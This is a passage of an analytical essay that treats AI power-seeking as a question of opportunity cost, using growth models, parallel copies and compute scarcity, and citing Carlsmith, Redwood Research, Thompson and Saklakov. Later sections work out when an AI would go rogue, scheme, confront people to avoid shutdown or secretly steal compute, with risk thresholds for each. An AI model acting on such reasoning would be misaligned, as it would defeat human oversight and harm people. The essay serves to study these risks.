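A constant growth rate is unrealistic, and the rule can fail without one. Suppose the agent's compute grows by only 5 percent in the first period, while it designs a better chip, and by 60 percent in the second, when it uses the design. Under the rule, which compares one period of gaining resources with none, the agent would produce at once and make 1,000. If it stays with the project for both periods, it has 168 units of compute for the remaining eight and makes 1,344. An agent that can plan several periods ahead might therefore accept losses that look unrecoverable at first.

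Growth can also run into limits. The agent in the 100-unit model reaches 2.8 billion units of compute only because nothing in the model runs out. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (Camacho, Ruan and Zou, 2025) reworks the standard growth model with linear production to account for finite physical inputs. *Dynamic Optimization with a Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Technology* (Kamihigashi and Roy, 2004) keeps satisfaction linear but lets production jump or speed up at certain sizes. It shows that every optimal path then either shrinks toward zero or reaches a steady state in finite time.

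Other people's resistance is another limit. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an AI that wants only paperclips and values power purely as a means of getting materials for them. He arranges people in order of strength from 0 to 1. An AI of strength y can take everything that weaker people own, but it has to spend c(y) on reaching that strength. If f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, the AI chooses y to make

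∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

as large as possible. It gains from becoming slightly stronger whenever the next person's property is worth more than the extra strength costs. If that is true all the way up, it takes everything.

If it isn't, the AI may stop partway. Suppose everyone owns the same amount, so that f(s) = 1, and strength costs y². The AI should stop at y = 1/2, where it takes half of all property and has a quarter left after paying for its strength. Enough strength to take everything would cost as much as all the property in the world. Gans's AI stops because its opponents become too expensive to overcome, while the 100-unit agent stops because it is running out of time. Gans's model also makes resistance too easy to overcome in one respect, because the weaker people can't form coalitions.

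Resistance would also make the 100-unit agent stop gaining resources earlier. If its growth rate fell from 20 percent in the first period to 15 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, it should gain resources for two periods and then produce, for a total of 1,104.

Gans also argues that an AI might never seek power if it had to delegate the job. He assumes that it can improve itself only by creating specialist AIs, and that a specialist in gaining power would want only more power. The specialist would soon be stronger than its creator and would keep whatever it took, so a paperclip AI that foresaw this wouldn't switch it on. The argument depends on the specialist having a different goal, because Gans's conditions for a loss of control wouldn't hold if the AI could make a specialist that also wanted paperclips.

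### An agent with only one aim

The 100-unit agent can't fail, its goal has no upper limit, and it cares about nothing else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Suppose the agent has similar scruples and can gain compute only by harming people. Gaining resources for four periods gives it 244 extra units of output, so if it regards the harm as worse than losing those units, it should produce from the start.

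With a horizon of 100 periods, the same agent would gain more than 16 billion units of output, so a scruple it weighs at a few hundred units would no longer stop it. Thorstad calls a similar possibility "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He accepts that training may give AI systems somewhat mistaken goals but argues that nobody has given good reason to expect goals that badly mistaken.

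## Parallel copies and general-purpose computing power

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers that any suitable computer can load and run. If a thousand computers load it, a thousand copies can work at the same time. A reader commenting on the essay *What about the horses* estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

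Compute limits how much a system that can run many copies can do, much as the hours in a day limit a person. If each copy needs one chip, a system with 1,000 chips has 1,000 copy-hours to use every hour.

The surgeon who sent a second body to serve as mayor gave up nothing because that body had nothing else to do. If the second body can also perform surgery, she loses an income of k by sending it to the town hall, just as she would if she had only one body, and the same is true of a thousandth. Having many copies lowers the opportunity cost of using one only if the work available to the last copies is less useful than the work available to the first.

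### Dividing the effort

Copies make the choice between seeking power and doing other work less stark. A person usually has to choose between whole careers, because a job like cabinet minister can't be done for 1 percent of the week. If gaining power requires three years of winning over officials, a system with 1,000 copies can assign ten of them to it and leave the other 990 at their work.

If the ten copies would have solved more proteins than their influence ever makes possible, the system solves fewer proteins overall by reassigning them, however small a share of its copies they are.

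Having many copies helps more when one copy's success benefits all the others. Suppose one copy, working full-time, can maintain access to a faster network that makes every other copy 1 percent more productive. A group of ten gives up one copy's output and gains only 0.09 of a copy's output, so it loses overall. A group of 1,000 gives up the same amount and gains about ten copies' output. Many kinds of power work like the network. A favorable regulation might take the same effort to obtain whether it benefits ten copies or a million, so a large group can have good reason to pursue power that a single copy would rightly ignore. A large company has the same advantage over a small one when it hires a lobbyist.

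### When extra copies add little

Diverting a copy from the main task also sacrifices less output if the task can't make good use of that copy. By contrast, if a job that would take one copy 1,000 hours can be fully divided, 1,000 copies can finish it in one hour, and moving 100 of them to another purpose cuts the group's output by 10 percent.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the job must be done one step at a time, by one copy at a time. That part takes 50 hours however many copies there are. A thousand copies finish the other 950 hours of work in 0.95 hours, so the whole job takes 50.95 hours. With 900 copies it takes 51.06 hours, and in both cases nearly all the copies are idle for most of that time.

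Computer scientists calculate this with Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If s is the share of the job that has to happen in sequence and N is the number of copies, then

speed relative to one copy = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

The denominator is the time the job takes, as a fraction of the time one copy would need. The sequential part takes s, and the rest takes (1 − s)/N because N copies share it. With s = 0.05, a thousand copies are 19.63 times as fast as one, and 900 copies are 19.59 times as fast, so moving 100 copies to other work reduces the speed by 0.2 percent. However many copies there are, they can't be more than 20 times as fast as one, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

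| Share of the job in sequence | Speed with 1,000 copies | Speed with 900 copies | Loss from moving 100 copies | Loss from moving 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 474 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 1% | 91.0 | 90.1 | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 19.63 | 19.59 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The opportunity cost is close to zero only when extra copies add little to the main task, and in that case gaining more copies would add little too. Suppose the 100 copies acquire 20 new ones, the same rate of return as in the 100-unit model. The job with a 5 percent sequential part would then run less than 0.04 percent faster, so the system has hardly any reason to seek more compute for it. It might still want other kinds of power, such as access to faster chips for the sequential steps or a guarantee that nobody will switch it off.

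Amdahl's law also assumes a single job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson proposed a calculation in which the problem grows with the number of processors. If the system instead has 20 jobs like this one and gives 50 copies to each, moving 100 copies away cuts total output by 3 percent. With 1,000 such jobs, one for each copy, the loss is 10 percent again. So the 0.2 percent figure is the full opportunity cost only when the waiting copies have no other job they could do.

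Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Another copy writing code might only lengthen the queue. But the paper also reports that employees have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. A copy waiting for a reviewer could therefore often start on something else.

Estimates of how much such bottlenecks matter vary widely. Anthropic has claimed that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. Under Amdahl's law, that guess implies that about three-eighths of the work doesn't speed up at all.

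METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. If METR is right, extra copies at Anthropic still have valuable work to do, and moving them would mean giving up that work.

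The chips needed to run another copy may be useful even when the copy itself would not be. If researchers and their AI assistants are all waiting for experiments to finish, one more assistant adds little, but its chips could run the next experiment sooner. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its filing for a stock market listing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The opportunity cost of running a copy is therefore the value of the best alternative use of its chips, whether or not that use involves another copy.

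### Whether compute could become abundant

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that there wouldn't be enough compute for every worthwhile task to have all the chips it needed. If he is right, an AI would have no leftover chips to gain power with. His essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) is mainly about jobs. Smith accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every task, but thinks that people could still have well-paid work, because AI needs compute, the world has only a limited amount of it at any one time, and human brains don't use any.

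Smith kept the central example of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* when he republished it in 2026. In a one-hour appointment, an AI doctor using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value, and a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 of value if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human should see the patient. The human has what economists call a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that she gives up less by practicing it than the AI does.

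Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this reasoning to radiology. A radiologist gives up relatively little by talking to a patient and considering the wider case, whereas the compute an AI would need for the same work could be used to diagnose thousands of other scans.

One of Smith's readers objected that compute might become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied that abundant AI would make society richer and that people would spend their new wealth, which would raise the demand for AI. The best uses of a chip would then be worth more, so its opportunity cost would rise even as chips became cheap to make. He concluded that the amount of AI doesn't matter as long as someone has to choose where to use it.

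That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the supply of problems worth solving grows along with the supply of compute. If compute grew faster, there could be almost no useful work for the last chips. An AI would still have to choose, but the opportunity cost could be tiny, like that of crossing the street to collect Carlsmith's billion-dollar check.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, the blogger Steve Newman objects that Smith's model depends on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions differ too much from those it was made for. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. According to the summary in *What about the horses*, the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett accept that human labor would keep some value but think it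 might be worth less than a person needs to live on.

These objections to Smith's optimism about wages apply even if compute is scarce. Wages could fall below subsistence because AI had such valuable uses for scarce resources. Smith acknowledges this danger with energy, which people and AI both need. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He thinks something similar happened to horses after motor vehicles arrived, when the city land and labor used to keep horses had more profitable uses.

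Smith's argument is a good reason to think compute will have an opportunity cost, but gaining power could still be a good use of it. When chips have more valuable uses, gaining another chip is worth more too. An AI that gives up $2,000 worth of engineering to obtain another chip can then use that chip for engineering. It could also keep its own chips on engineering and pay people to lobby, since they would be giving up less valuable work.

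### Chips, electricity and agents in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies have had little compute to spare. Anthropic's filing describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", Tom's Hardware reports. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, including about $2.4 billion on serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in nearly $7 on average. An additional dollar might bring in less, but since demand exceeds supply, diverting chips from customers would probably reduce the company's sales.

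Money hasn't solved the shortage quickly. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), but *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that it is struggling to secure enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. The company also depends heavily on chips from a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit) lists natural disasters, power-grid disruptions and trade restrictions among the events that could interrupt the supply.

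Electricity is another constraint. A new data center may need a grid connection, grid upgrades and more generating capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users.

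The shortage may not last. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but rose by only about 45 percent in the third. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that about 80 percent of the $518 billion or more that Anthropic expected to spend on compute over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If customers stopped buying more, Anthropic could already have paid for more chips than it needed to serve them. Research, which already uses most of the compute, might use many of the extra chips, but some could be mostly idle for a while.

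Anthropic already runs many agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000.

One percent of those agents would be 300. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents used about $18,000 worth of compute over 800 hours of work, or a little over $22 an hour. At that rate, 300 agents running around the clock would use about $160,000 worth of compute a day, though this is a rough estimate because agents vary in how much compute they need. That is far more than most people could spend on gaining influence, but only about a third of 1 percent of the roughly $49 million a day that Anthropic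 spent on compute in the first half of the year.

### Who allocates the compute

Those 300 agents can't ordinarily reassign themselves. Companies decide how much compute goes to each purpose and which tasks the copies work on. Raj reports, for example, that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development.

The company's opportunity cost can therefore be very different from the model's, which makes the market price of compute a poor guide to what a copy gives up by seeking power. Suppose a copy has ten hours of running time to write a program and spends two of them trying to gain influence. The company loses two hours of programming. If the copy wants the program to be as good as possible, it loses something it values too. But if it finishes the program in eight hours and would otherwise have to stop, it gives up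 nothing by spending the last two on gaining influence. A copy that doesn't care about the program at all could neglect it from the start without giving up anything it values, at least until someone noticed.

Scarcity matters more directly to an AI that controls its own compute, because it can use the chips for whatever it values most or rent them out. Smith assumes in his essay that people own the AI, although he worries that AI might one day demand and get ownership of its means of production.

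A model needs authority over all 1,000 of its copies to move 100 of them to seeking power. Without that authority, it would have to persuade or deceive the people who assign the work, or find a way to run copies without permission. It would therefore need some power before it could use its copies to gain more while giving up so little other work.

### Resources with many uses

General-purpose compute is worth acquiring partly because an agent can decide later how to use it. Suppose a system will need to work on either proteins or weather forecasts next year, and each is equally likely. A specialized protein machine would be worth 10 in the first case and nothing in the second, for an average of 5. A general-purpose machine that is slower with proteins but can also forecast the weather might be worth 8 in either case, so the system should acquire general-purpose machines.

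But diverting a machine with many uses can also mean giving up more, because adding a possible use can raise the value of the machine's best alternative and can never lower it. Suppose the system can rent out any of its machines this week for money and influence worth 6. If a machine's only other use is simulating proteins, which is worth 5, the system should rent it out. If the machine could also produce a weather forecast worth 9, the system should keep it.

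When a system uses chips to gain more chips, these two effects largely offset each other. The new chips are as versatile as the old ones, so versatility raises the value of both what the system gives up and what it gets. The decision then depends mainly on how many chips it gains and how long it has to use them, as in the 100-unit model.

Fungibility favors seeking power most clearly when an agent can trade something specialized for something general, as a cellist does when she plays at weddings for money. Trading something general for something specialized is less attractive. A system that uses its chips to gain control of one town's water supply gives up everything else the chips could have done, and that control may have few uses.

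Resources are also less interchangeable in practice than in these examples. Anthropic can shift compute between research and customers, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so money that arrives today may not become working chips until next year. Energy is even harder to turn into compute. Smith cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that compute has its own bottlenecks. An agent with only a few months to act would have to treat money, energy and chips as different resources.

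### Coordinating the copies

Extra copies can slow a job down because they may have to spend more and more time communicating, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. Suppose that each copy adds about seven seconds (0.002 hours) of coordination to the 1,000-hour job with a 5 percent sequential part. A thousand copies then take 52.95 hours, while 900 take 52.86, so removing 100 copies speeds the job up slightly. The job finishes soonest with about 690 copies. A well-organized system would already have taken the surplus copies off the job, and their opportunity cost would depend on what else it had found for them to do.

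Gaining power involves sequential steps too. A hundred copies writing to the same official won't earn her trust a hundred times as fast as one. Anthropic makes a similar point about intelligence, which can't move up an election date set by a constitution or build a long friendship in a weekend. A system may therefore need only a few copies to win the official's trust, which keeps the opportunity cost low, but it will still have to wait. If it uses more copies to approach more officials, the copies have to keep track of one another's promises.

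Even choosing which copies should stop working to bargain for chips requires some arrangement. If a thousand identical copies reason the same way, they might all conclude that someone should bargain, and all stop working. They could avoid this without communicating if each stopped with a probability of 10 percent. Usually between about 80 and 120 would then stop.

Copies can already cooperate on some kinds of work. In the Anthropic experiment that used $18,000 of compute, agents working in parallel shared findings as they studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People also chose the problem and wrote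 the scoring rubric, so the agents didn't have to agree on what to pursue.

### Whether copies share one goal

Copies of a model start with the same weights, but they don't necessarily have the same goal. They do if every copy aims to get protein structures solved, regardless of which copy solves them. If each aims to finish its own assignment, their goals are similar but can conflict, just as two candidates for mayor can't both win. Instructions can also give copies conflicting goals, for example when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller.

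Whether any copy seeks power can depend on whether the copies share a goal. Suppose one copy can spend an hour bargaining and obtain 200 extra hours of running time, which 1,000 copies will share equally. If they all care about the same result, giving up one hour to get 200 is worthwhile. But a copy that cares only about its own assignment would give up an hour and get back 12 minutes, so it would rather leave the bargaining to another copy. If they all reason this way, none of them bargains, although each would be better off if another did.

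The group could solve this by giving the bargainer a larger share of the running time, but the copies would then have to agree on the share and trust one another to keep to it. A shared goal removes that difficulty and would also let Gans's paperclip AI delegate the pursuit of power without losing control, as long as the copies it sent still had the goal of making paperclips months later.

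## Career lock-in and the cost of a failed attempt

Career lock-in can make a failed attempt cost more than the income lost during it. Suppose a doctor takes two years off to run for office and loses. If she can return to her old post, she has given up two years' income. If she has fallen out of practice and earns 20 percent less for the remaining 25 years of her career, she gives up another five years' income, so lock-in raises the cost of the campaign from two years' income to seven.

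An AI system with copies to spare might also hold back from seeking power if it couldn't undo the attempt.

### Why people get locked into careers

Professional training is specialized. Knowing how to repair a heart valve doesn't help anyone draft a budget, and a surgeon who stops operating loses skill. Her reputation as a surgeon doesn't help her much in politics either, because the people who would trust her to operate may have no opinion of her as a legislator. Starting late also leaves fewer years to benefit from the training. Someone who retrains at 45 might use the new skills for 20 years, rather than the 40 that were possible by starting at 25.

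Stein, Wang and colleagues measured part of this effect by calculating how far scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work. They found a "pivot penalty", meaning the further people moved, the less impact their new work had. People who moved further also had more difficulty getting published. The penalty has grown over the past five decades. The main analysis covered 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia.

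The penalty held even when many scientists turned to the same urgent problem at once. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that the researchers analyzed 83,000 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. These papers had more impact than the average paper, but the further scientists had moved from their earlier work to write them, the less impact they had. Citations depend on the quality of the work and how well readers know the author, so it is hard to tell how much of the penalty comes from missing skills. Wang told Physics World that changing direction seems to carry a penalty "at least initially", which leaves open how much of it is permanent.

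Lock-in can also keep people in power once they have it. A doctor who has spent ten years in parliament has less of a medical career to go back to, so she gives up less by standing again than she did the first time.

### What an AI loses by changing tasks

An AI system that spends a week bargaining for chips can return to work on protein structures with no loss of skill. Running a model doesn't ordinarily change its stored file, so using one skill doesn't erode another. Some models are trained so heavily in one field that they are poor at others. This limits what they can try, but trying something else doesn't set them back.

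An AI system that can return to its old work loses little from a brief failed attempt to gain power. If it bargains for a week and fails, it gives up a week of protein work and nothing afterwards. But its old work also keeps its full value as an alternative, unlike the medical career of the doctor in parliament, which loses value over time. The system therefore gives up as much in its tenth year of seeking power as in its first, as long as that work is still there.

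Reputation might restrict an AI more than a person. If a company catches an accountant stealing, it has little reason to suspect everyone else who studied accounting. But copies of one model are likely to have similar goals, as Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay. If operators catch one copy stealing compute, they have good reason to distrust the others and might withdraw the whole model.

Whether lost years matter to an AI is more complicated. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that a digital superintelligence would have no natural lifespan, because it could be restored from a backup, and would therefore care more about the distant future than people do. This might be true of an AI that nobody could switch off. Today's systems, however, depend on companies that assign their tasks, end their deployments, retrain them and replace them with newer models.

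Retraining has no close equivalent in a human career, because it might change an AI's goals. A surgeon who runs for office and loses still has the goals that made her run.

### Acting early, or not at all

A short expected life gives some AI systems a reason to hurry. *Can the AI afford to wait* describes a model that is still in training and has a goal its developers didn't intend. If it waits, it may become more capable and more likely to win a confrontation. But further training could change its goal, or its developers could correct it or replace it with a better model. On this account, the model would weigh "goal decay" against its improving chances of winning.

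Suppose a model's attempt to gain power has a 20 percent chance of success now, and this rises by 10 percentage points a month. Each month there is also a 20 percent chance that the developers will retrain or retire the model before it acts. Waiting one month gives it an overall chance of 24 percent (0.8 × 0.3). Waiting two or three months gives it about 26 percent, and the chance falls with longer waits. If the monthly chance of retraining or retirement were 40 percent, the model would do best to act at once. If it were 5 percent, the model would do best to wait eight months, when an attempt would be certain to succeed if the model had not been retrained or retired.

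*Can the AI afford to wait* concludes that the first serious attempt to gain power might come from a system much weaker than people usually imagine, perhaps still below human level at many tasks. People would have a better chance of stopping an attempt by such a system. But a model with a 20 percent chance of success has reason to try only if its alternatives are poor.

Power can also be useless to an agent with little time left. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes. Hacking into more computers might help in principle, but there may not be time to gain access and then use them. The 100-unit agent gains nothing by seeking more compute when it has six periods or fewer left.

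An AI's incentive to seek power depends on how long its goal lasts compared with its chance to act. If it cares only about a coding task, power that arrives after the task ends is worthless to it. If it wants as many paperclips as possible over the next century, it has a reason to act early, because being replaced next month wouldn't end its interest in the outcome but would remove its chance to influence it.

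Such a model could instead try to help a later one take power, an option that Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines. A schemer here is an AI that strategically works against its developers while hiding its aims. An early schemer has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Its efforts succeed only if a later model takes power and is willing to serve the early schemer's goals.

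Redwood Research doubts that an early schemer could easily rely on the next model to pursue its goals. The next model might want something different, especially if each model wants things for itself. The early schemer could try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to work in secret and with less feedback than its own developers had, and they failed to give it the goals they intended. Redwood concludes that an early schemer might do better to make a deal with people.

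### Carlsmith's comparison

Whether an AI should take such a deal depends on what else it could do. Carlsmith compares an AI's best non-rogue option with its best "rogue" one, where going rogue means seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended. The comparison applies only if the AI's plans guide its behavior, it considers going rogue, and it cares about outcomes far enough ahead for power to help.

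His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on the chance of success and the four attitudes shown in the table.

| Carlsmith's term | What it refers to | In the employee's case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rogue satisfaction | How good the best non-rogue option is | How much she likes her job and salary |
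| Ambition | How much the agent values what it gets by succeeding | How much she wants $10 million, given that she would have to live abroad under a new identity |
| Inhibition | How much the agent dislikes what it has to do to succeed | How much she objects to lying and stealing |
| Failure aversion | How much the agent wants to avoid trying and failing | How much she fears being caught |

Carlsmith assigns no numbers to these attitudes and doesn't assume that agents calculate expected values exactly, but a rough calculation shows how the parts fit together. Let N be the value of the best non-rogue option, A the value of the payoff, I the cost of what the agent has to do to get it, F the cost of failure, and p the chance of success. Going rogue is then better when

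p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > N

Suppose the employee values her job at 40, a successful theft at 90 (100 for the money and life in hiding, minus 10 for the lying and stealing), and a failed theft at −20 on average. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 35 to her, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 55 percent, or about 73 percent if a promotion raised the value of her job to 60.

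The opportunity cost of the theft is N, the life she would have had by staying honest. Her scruples and fear of prison are costs of a different kind, because they would count against the theft even if she had no job to lose. Failing also doesn't always mean losing N. If she can't get into the payment system and nobody notices, she can go to work as usual the next day, which is much better than prison.

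The company can affect almost every part of this calculation. It can make the system harder to hack, or make the job more attractive. Carlsmith calls this "option control", and he calls changing what an agent wants or refuses to do "motivation control". He argues that most of the safety we have around other people comes from a mixture of both, as when we lock banks and also teach children not to steal.

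He thinks an AI with imperfect goals might still behave well if its lawful work were satisfying enough and an attempted theft were likely enough to fail. In his view, too much discussion has focused on the extremes, where either the AI can be trusted with unlimited power or the safeguards hold no matter what it wants.

### When taking over would be easy

Much of this calculation becomes irrelevant if an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith finds that the classic case for AI risk relies on a slightly stronger position, in which the AI could take over easily by many routes. An AI in that position would have almost no reason to worry about failure. Its inhibitions would also matter less, because it could probably find a route that didn't violate them. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might mislead people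 in a way it didn't classify as lying.

In the formula, p is then close to 1 and I close to 0, so the AI needs only a slight preference for A over N. A might also easily exceed N, because an AI that takes over may be able to continue its old work afterwards with far more resources. It would give up only what the takeover delayed or destroyed, along with anything it valued about its relationship with people.

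Inhibitions could still matter if developers had substantial control over them. Carlsmith suggests that an AI with firm aversions to manipulation, hacking and anything people wouldn't approve of might have very few routes to power left. Takeover could also be worth less to the AI if it badly damaged the world, or if the AI needed help from other AIs with different goals and so had to share control with them.

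Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI abilities increased extremely fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, some working on security, and other developers' systems might not be far behind. He is more worried that several AIs could take over together, or that people could lose control as different AIs went rogue independently.

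### Trade as the alternative to takeover

Matthew Barnett argues that an AI might have good reason not to take over the world even if it could. It could instead work within a system of law and trade, and become rich enough to buy whatever its goal required. A war would use up resources and might end in defeat. Even if humans were easy to defeat, he argues, they would also be less of a threat, so the AI would gain less by defeating them. An AI that wanted only paperclips should trade if trade would leave it with even one more paperclip than a takeover.

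This argument is weaker the more easily the AI could win. A quick, nearly certain victory would involve little waste or risk, and the AI would gain other people's property while keeping its own. If it planned to build across the solar system, a war that set it back 50 years might be a minor loss. It might also have a reason to attack people who were no threat by themselves, since they could later build a rival AI. Barnett doubts that any AI will be in such a strong position, mainly because he expects many AIs of comparable power to compete with one another. His case for trade is much stronger if they do than if a single AI dominates.

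Thompson models the choice between trade and theft using an AI that wants zinc owned by people. The AI would rather steal the zinc than pay for it, unless it expects a government to punish the theft. The threat of punishment is credible only if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it.

Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish. If it takes everything, it gets S now but only s in each later period, because people move away or have little reason to produce more. If it takes a smaller share, it gets T every period, where T lies between s and S. It does better to limit itself when

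δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ is the weight the AI gives to the next period relative to this one. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI should limit itself as long as δ is at least 0.5.

In Thompson's final case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, and people respond by producing only enough for themselves. Robbing them isn't worthwhile, because the AI has better uses for the energy and compute robbery would take. If it is patient enough, it pays them in advance for more zinc. Otherwise, it ignores them. Theft therefore has an opportunity cost even for an AI that nobody can resist.

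However, Thompson's AI can show restraint and still dominate people. An AI that takes a fixed share of everything people make, and that they can neither punish nor escape, already has power over them. In that case, the model is more about how the AI would use its power than whether it would seek it.

### The threat of being switched off

The value of an AI's non-rogue option also depends on how long people will let it keep running. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward of r in each step but faces a probability p that people will shut it down before the next. It can confront them instead, which costs C and one step's reward but removes the threat for good. If γ is the weight on the next step relative to this one, the two options are worth

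cooperating: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))
confronting: γr/(1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step (p), cooperating is worth about 50r and confronting is worth 99r − C, so the AI should confront people unless the loss from doing so, C, exceeds about 49 steps' reward. If p were zero, the AI would have no reason to confront them, even if C were also zero. The same is true of a less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, that still faces the 1 percent risk.

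Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which considerably strengthens the case for it. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI would need about a 51 percent chance of success to justify confrontation, even if the attempt had no other downside.

Patience makes Saklakov's AI more likely to confront people, but makes Thompson's AI more likely to restrain itself. The results differ because Thompson's AI depends on zinc that people will produce, so harming them reduces its income. Saklakov's AI earns the same reward with or without human help, and people affect its future only by threatening to end it. Whether a long-lived AI would favor peace therefore depends partly on how much it needs from people and how much they threaten it.

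### Making the lawful option better

Legal rights could make peaceful work more valuable to an AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (civil claims for harm). People and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both sides. They argue that, over a long period, these trades would be worth so much that peace would become the better strategy for both.

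The AI would also have to believe that people will keep their promises. Redwood Research proposes that a developer donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would represent the AI's interests and release the money if the AI kept its side of the deal. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists the limited authority of the people making the offer among the obstacles. A single company can't promise an AI a share of the distant future on behalf of everyone alive. The AI might also expect someone to confiscate its earnings.

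Opening negotiations can also be irreversible, because an AI that admits to having the wrong goals can't make its developers forget the admission, even if it doesn't remember the conversation. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies promise to compensate a model for admitting that it has the wrong goals.

People and AI may fail to reach a settlement even when one would be better for both. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that two common causes of war are especially likely between them. One is poor information, since people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work. The other is the difficulty of making credible commitments. For example, if an AI expects to lose an advantage when a newer model arrives, a promise to treat it well afterwards may not persuade it to wait.

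### Risk in the 100-unit model

Gaining resources first raised the 100-unit agent's output from 1,000 units to about 1,244, without any danger of losing what it had. Now suppose that it can grow at 20 percent only by secretly taking other people's compute. When it begins, there is a single risk q that its operators will catch it and shut it down before it has produced anything. Taking the risk increases its expected output when

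(1 − q) × 1,244 > 1,000

This is true if the risk q is below about 19.6 percent. At 10 percent, the agent can expect about 1,120 units, so it should go ahead. At 25 percent, it can expect only 933, so it should produce from the start.

A safe, lawful way to grow would make the agent more cautious. If it could buy compute openly and grow by 15 percent per period, its best plan would be to grow for three periods and then produce, which would yield about 1,065 units in total. The highest risk it should accept would then fall to about 14.4 percent (1 − 1,065/1,244).

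| Growth rate of the lawful route | Best total without risk | Highest risk worth taking for 20 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| No lawful route | 1,000 | 19.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 19.6% |
| 15% | 1,065 | 14.4% |
| 18% | 1,163 | 6.5% |
| 20% | 1,244 | 0% |

A lawful route with 10 percent growth makes no difference because, with only ten periods, the agent does better by producing from the start than by taking that route. From 12 percent up, faster growth raises the opportunity cost of stealing. At 20 percent, the agent has nothing to gain by stealing.

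Unreliable promises weaken this effect. Suppose the agent can grow lawfully at 15 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone will confiscate the extra compute just before it starts producing. Its best lawful plan is to grow for two periods, with an expected output of about 1,032 units. It should accept a risk of up to about 17 percent to steal instead.

The acceptable risk also depends on the punishment for failure. If there is no lawful route and a failed attempt still leaves the agent able to make 600 units, it can accept a risk of failure of almost 38 percent. If it considers failure as bad as losing 500 units, it should accept only about 14 percent.

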